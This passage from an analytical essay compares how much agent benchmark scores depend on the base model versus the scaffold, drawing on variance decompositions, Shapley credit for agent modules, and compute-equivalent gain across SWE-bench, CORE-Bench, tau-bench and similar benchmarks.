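It would be natural to conclude that the full leaderboard had exaggerated the effect of scaffolds. The variances behind the shares suggest a different explanation:

| | Model variance | Scaffold variance | Pair variance | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 166 runs | 1.66 | 1.19 | 0.29 | 53% |
| 35 overlapping runs | 5.11 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 81% |

The scaffold variance fell by less than a third, while the model variance tripled. If the model variance had stayed at 1.66, the model's share would have been only 59%. Most of the increase in the model's share therefore comes from a wider spread of models, as in the invented example. The estimates are rough because the smaller set has only ten models and ten scaffolds. Bulut's 95% intervals run from 54% to 93% for the model and from 2% to 39% for the scaffold.

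He got a firmer result from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks whose leaderboard has more overlap and repeated attempts. The model accounts for 88% (with an interval of 82% to 93%), the scaffold for 8%, and the particular pairing of the two for 4%. Even 8% can matter to a developer, because on a task that an average agent solves half the time, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average raises the chance of success to about 62%, compared with about 82% for a model one standard deviation better.

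*Coding Agents Have Converged* suggests a much smaller gap between model and scaffold effects on SWE-bench Verified. Its analysis of 20 combinations of seven models and ten scaffolds puts the difference between the best and worst effects at 48 percentage points for models and 38 for scaffolds. The paper warns that these ranges are not shares of variance. Squaring each range and dividing by the total, which approximates a variance calculation, gives about 62% for models and 38% for scaffolds. Both figures fall inside Bulut's intervals for the overlapping runs, so the two analyses conflict less than their headline numbers suggest.

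By another measure in the same paper, scores varied more across scaffolds than across models. The median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 points for models that ran in several scaffolds, while the median gap between the best and worst model was 12.0 points for scaffolds that ran several models.

The simple sum explains 98.9% of the variation in the 20 scores, but it uses 16 adjustable numbers, and six of nine direct tests still found pair effects. In Bulut's overlapping runs, for example, an agent from the software company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best average result (53%) but gave GPT-4o one of its worst (26%, compared with 38% to 39% with two other scaffolds).

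A scaffold's software can also change while its name stays the same. Three submissions that paired EPAM's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Teams also choose their own pairings, so a good team may combine a good scaffold with a strong model and tune the two together. Neither analysis can show how random pairings of models and scaffolds would have performed.

### Two scaffolds that barely differ

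A planned experiment can avoid the gaps in a leaderboard. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two scaffolds, across eight scientific domains and more than 25,000 runs. The tasks included simulating molecules, identifying ions in a solution and working out the layout of a hidden circuit. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute 41.4% of the explained variance to the base model and 1.5% to the scaffold.

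The two scaffolds were ReAct and structured tool calling. Both run the same loop with the same tools, and they differ mainly in whether the model writes its actions as ordinary text or as formal tool calls. Neither adds a planner or a new kind of memory. The 1.5% credited to the scaffold therefore reflects a change of format, and a wider range of scaffolds could have produced a much larger figure. The models differed widely, with the strongest and weakest more than five standard deviations apart on reasoning questions about identifying ions.

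The 41.4% also can't be compared directly with Bulut's 81%, because it is the share attributed to reasoning ability, not to the model in Bulut's sense. Ríos-García and colleagues estimated reasoning ability from separate test questions for each model in each domain, so a model that reasons well about circuits and badly about spectra gets a different value for each. They attribute another 30.1% to the domain and scope of the task, which Bulut handles separately as task difficulty.

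In a further experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents much more help than either scaffold provides by starting each run with steps copied from an earlier successful one. In routine work such as building a machine-learning pipeline, one or two copied steps were enough to raise the success rate. Where the agent had to form and test hypotheses, it improved only when given nearly the whole solution. This supports their view that scaffolding couldn't repair the models' reasoning on the harder problems. But it also shows that useful scaffolding can help a lot on other tasks, which can't be inferred from an average of 1.5% across two similar scaffolds.

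### Holding the price constant

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *Just a Wrapper?* (2026). They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports accuracy and cost on benchmarks that include coding, web browsing, scientific work and airline customer service. Their data cover 18 models, typically tested in both a general-purpose scaffold and one built for the benchmark.

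The benchmark and the logarithm of the price together accounted for about 52% of the variation in accuracy, measured in log-odds. Adding the identity of the scaffold to these two predictors improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

A stronger model usually costs more to run, so when the calculation includes price, it credits part of the model's advantage to price before comparing models with scaffolds. This is the right approach for someone with a fixed budget, but it understates the model's contribution for someone who wants the highest score and can pay for it. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, which Gundlach and colleagues equate to roughly two years of falling prices for AI models.

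*Agent Evaluation Reliability* analyses data from the same leaderboard without controlling for price and finds about even odds that models vary more than scaffolds. Price may not be the only reason the results differ, since the paper also counts 54 model configurations and uses another statistical method. However, it finds an 84% probability that the choice of scaffold influences which tasks an agent solves more than the choice of model does. Two scaffolds can have the same average score but solve different tasks.

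The range of models tested also matters. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research results from the original code, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* finds that model rankings are more consistent across scaffolds than on any other benchmark it covers. Gundlach and colleagues find that the ranking tends to reverse between two of the scaffolds, CORE-Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code. A likely explanation is that the Claude Code results come from Claude models, which are closer together in ability than the full field. Rankings can be consistent across scaffolds for a wide range of models even if the order of a few similar models changes.

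Pairing a particular model with a particular scaffold can have a very large effect. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran models on a corrected, 39-task version of this benchmark. The last column shows results with Claude Code for Opus and Codex CLI for GPT-5.4. Reasoning settings varied somewhat between scaffolds.

| | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
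|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

CORE-Agent is the best scaffold for Opus and by far the worst for GPT-5.4. Opus leads GPT-5.4 by 49 points in CORE-Agent but trails it by 2.5 in OpenCode, so an average model effect would describe neither case. Part of the cause was that GPT-5.4 read its answers off images of charts 56% of the time in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. This often failed when the model had already stopped trying to run the original code. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable". The small shares Bulut attributes to model-scaffold pairs are consistent with this, because they average over many combinations, most of which behave fairly predictably.

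### Customer service

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports the nearest case to a social task, a small test on the retail part of τ-bench. In this test, an agent helps a simulated customer while following the shop's rules. The benchmark verifies outcomes by checking the final state of the shop's database. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the customer throughout.

The test crosses three models with the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark. Few-shot adds example conversations, and *act* has the model write its actions as text, without the reasoning that ReAct adds. Here are the numbers of tasks solved, out of 15:

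| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | Largest gap between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 11 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Largest gap between scaffolds | 3 | 3 | 4 | |

GPT-4o's results therefore differ by up to four tasks (0.267) across scaffolds, while the models differ by one task (0.067) under tool calling. Comparing the models under tool calling favours the argument that scaffolds matter more, since the models differ by three tasks in the few-shot scaffold.

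Applying the additive model to all twelve results attributes 70% of the variance between them to the scaffold, 19% to the model and 11% to the pairing of the two. But ReAct did worst with all three models, and excluding it lowers the scaffold's share to 21% and raises the model's to 56%. A single poor scaffold therefore determines whether the scaffold or the model gets more credit, just as adding one very weak and one very strong model did in the invented example. Including ReAct is reasonable if people still deploy it, but a developer who had seen these results would stop using it.

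These differences could also be due to chance. From ReAct to tool calling, GPT-4o did better on six tasks and worse on two, which is not statistically significant. If every combination of model and scaffold made 15 independent attempts with the same 61% chance of success, the number of successes would have a standard deviation of about 1.9 tasks. The actual standard deviation is 1.6. Using the same tasks for every combination should reduce the noise, but repeating one unchanged combination still moved its score by two tasks. The paper presents the figures as estimates only, and they can't settle whether scaffolds or models matter more in customer service.

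### Dividing credit among modules

A scaffold has several parts, so developers also need to know which ones help. The Shapley value, which Feng and colleagues used to credit utterances in a conversation, can also be used to credit modules. Each module's credit is its average contribution across every possible order of adding the modules. The same method can divide credit between a model upgrade and a scaffold change. In the 2024 simulation, it would assign 0.129 of the 0.226 total gain to the planning module and 0.097 to the switch from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

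*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide credit among an agent's four modules: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. All four initially run on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and a stronger model then replaces it in all 16 combinations of modules. The values measure how much the agent gains from a better model in each module, but not how much it gains from having the module.

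The score on a robot cooperation task rose from 8.9% to 92.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the stronger model. Reasoning accounts for 38.8 points of that increase, action for 31.9, planning for 11.4 and reflection for 1.7. One planner with complete information directs all the robots and none of them has to agree to anything, so the task isn't social in the sense used here, despite its name.

The algebra results show why the order of changes matters. When Claude took over only the planning, the score fell from 21.6% to 18.4%. When it also took over the action module, the score rose to 63.2%, and adding reasoning brought it to 78.0%. Better plans apparently didn't help on their own because the weaker model couldn't carry them out. Developers who want to improve a weak agent by having a strong model write its plans should first test whether this helps.

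Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, measured the value of having each component. He tested all 32 combinations of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on questions that require looking things up (HotpotQA) and on school maths (GSM8K). Neither task is social. These are the Shapley values for Llama-3.1-8B, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
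| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Using every component was never clearly the best choice. On HotpotQA, tools alone averaged 0.233 over ten repeats, compared with 0.177 for the full set. On GSM8K, the best combination (tools, structured reasoning and reflection) got 43% right, compared with 24% for the full set.

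Planning had a negative value on both tasks. In this experiment, it was an instruction to break the problem into subgoals, much like the opening prompt of the 2024 planning module. But a plan had less to contribute here because these questions don't involve a listener who needs to know the time of a party. Liu also limited the model to four steps of at most 256 tokens each, and a plan uses some of those tokens.

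The effect of adding scaffold components varied with the model. Adding reflection to tools lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's HotpotQA score by 0.072 and raised the 70-billion-parameter model's by the same amount. Extra components made almost no difference with Claude Haiku 4.5, although its score of about 0.40 left plenty of room to improve. This pattern would fit a theory in which a model must reach a certain capability to benefit from a scaffold and stops benefiting once it is more capable still. The evidence is thin, because the models come from different families and Liu repeated the test only on the smallest of the three.

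### Compute-equivalent gain

Scaffolds are hard to compare across tasks because points on one benchmark don't convert into points on another. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a model's training compute would have had to increase to produce the same improvement. Gundlach and colleagues report that some of the techniques in that study were equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 10 to 100, and that an agent scaffold called LATS was equivalent to a factor of about 10.

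If a score rises by b points each time training compute grows tenfold, then:

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(scaffold gain / b)

In the PaLM results on school maths, for example, going from 62 to 540 billion parameters added 8.3 points. If training compute grew in proportion to the number of parameters, that is an 8.7-fold increase in compute, so b is about 8.8 points per tenfold increase. Chain-of-thought prompting added 20.3 points to the 62-billion model, as much as training with about 200 times the compute would. The same prompting lowered the 8-billion model's score, which is equivalent to training with about 0.7 times the compute.

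The capability threshold is the point at which a scaffold's compute-equivalent gain starts to exceed the increase in compute that the next upgrade represents. A single figure for a scaffold, such as 10 times, leaves out the variation between models that the threshold argument is about. The figure of 200 also relies on extrapolating a trend far beyond the largest PaLM model.

A similar estimate is possible for one social scaffold, the two-step theory-of-mind prompt that Hwang and colleagues tested. On the same assumption, moving from the 3-billion to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model increases compute about 2.3 times. On SOTOPIA-Hard, the prompt improved the smaller model about as much as that upgrade did, making it equivalent to roughly 2.4 times the compute. On the full set of tasks, it was equivalent to only about 1.3 times. Both figures are based on goal ratings.

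The unit suits older models better than current ones, because an upgrade may now come from better data or more reinforcement learning as well as from a larger training run. It also leaves out running costs. A developer pays for training once, but a scaffold that simulates several replies before each utterance adds to the cost of every conversation.

### What a claim about scaffolds has to specify

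Whether changing the scaffold helps more than changing the model depends on the developer's current setup and the alternatives. In the customer-service test, GPT-4o solved 6 tasks with ReAct and 10 with tool calling. Keeping ReAct and replacing GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have raised the total from 6 to 8. For a developer already using GPT-4o with tool calling, none of the other three scaffolds did better, but Sonnet solved one more task. Setting chance aside, a developer using GPT-4o with ReAct would gain more by changing the scaffold, while one using GPT-4o with tool calling would gain more by changing the model.

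A useful claim about how much credit the model or the scaffold deserves should specify the current model, the proposed upgrade, both scaffolds with their versions, and the cost of each option. On the corrected CORE-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, with 97.4% accuracy, and cost about 60% less. The fair comparison for a social scaffold that makes a dozen model calls before each utterance is a stronger model at the same total cost.

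A capability-threshold claim has to specify the task, the scoring rule, and whether it concerns a model or a complete agent. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates how well nine benchmarks would reproduce their own rankings, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The estimates range from 0.94 to 0.99 for complete agents, but from 0.15 to 0.84 for models considered apart from their scaffolds. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the model estimates by at most 0.10, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having tried so few scaffolds. A team comparing models on social tasks may therefore learn more from running each model in a second scaffold than from writing another hundred scenarios.
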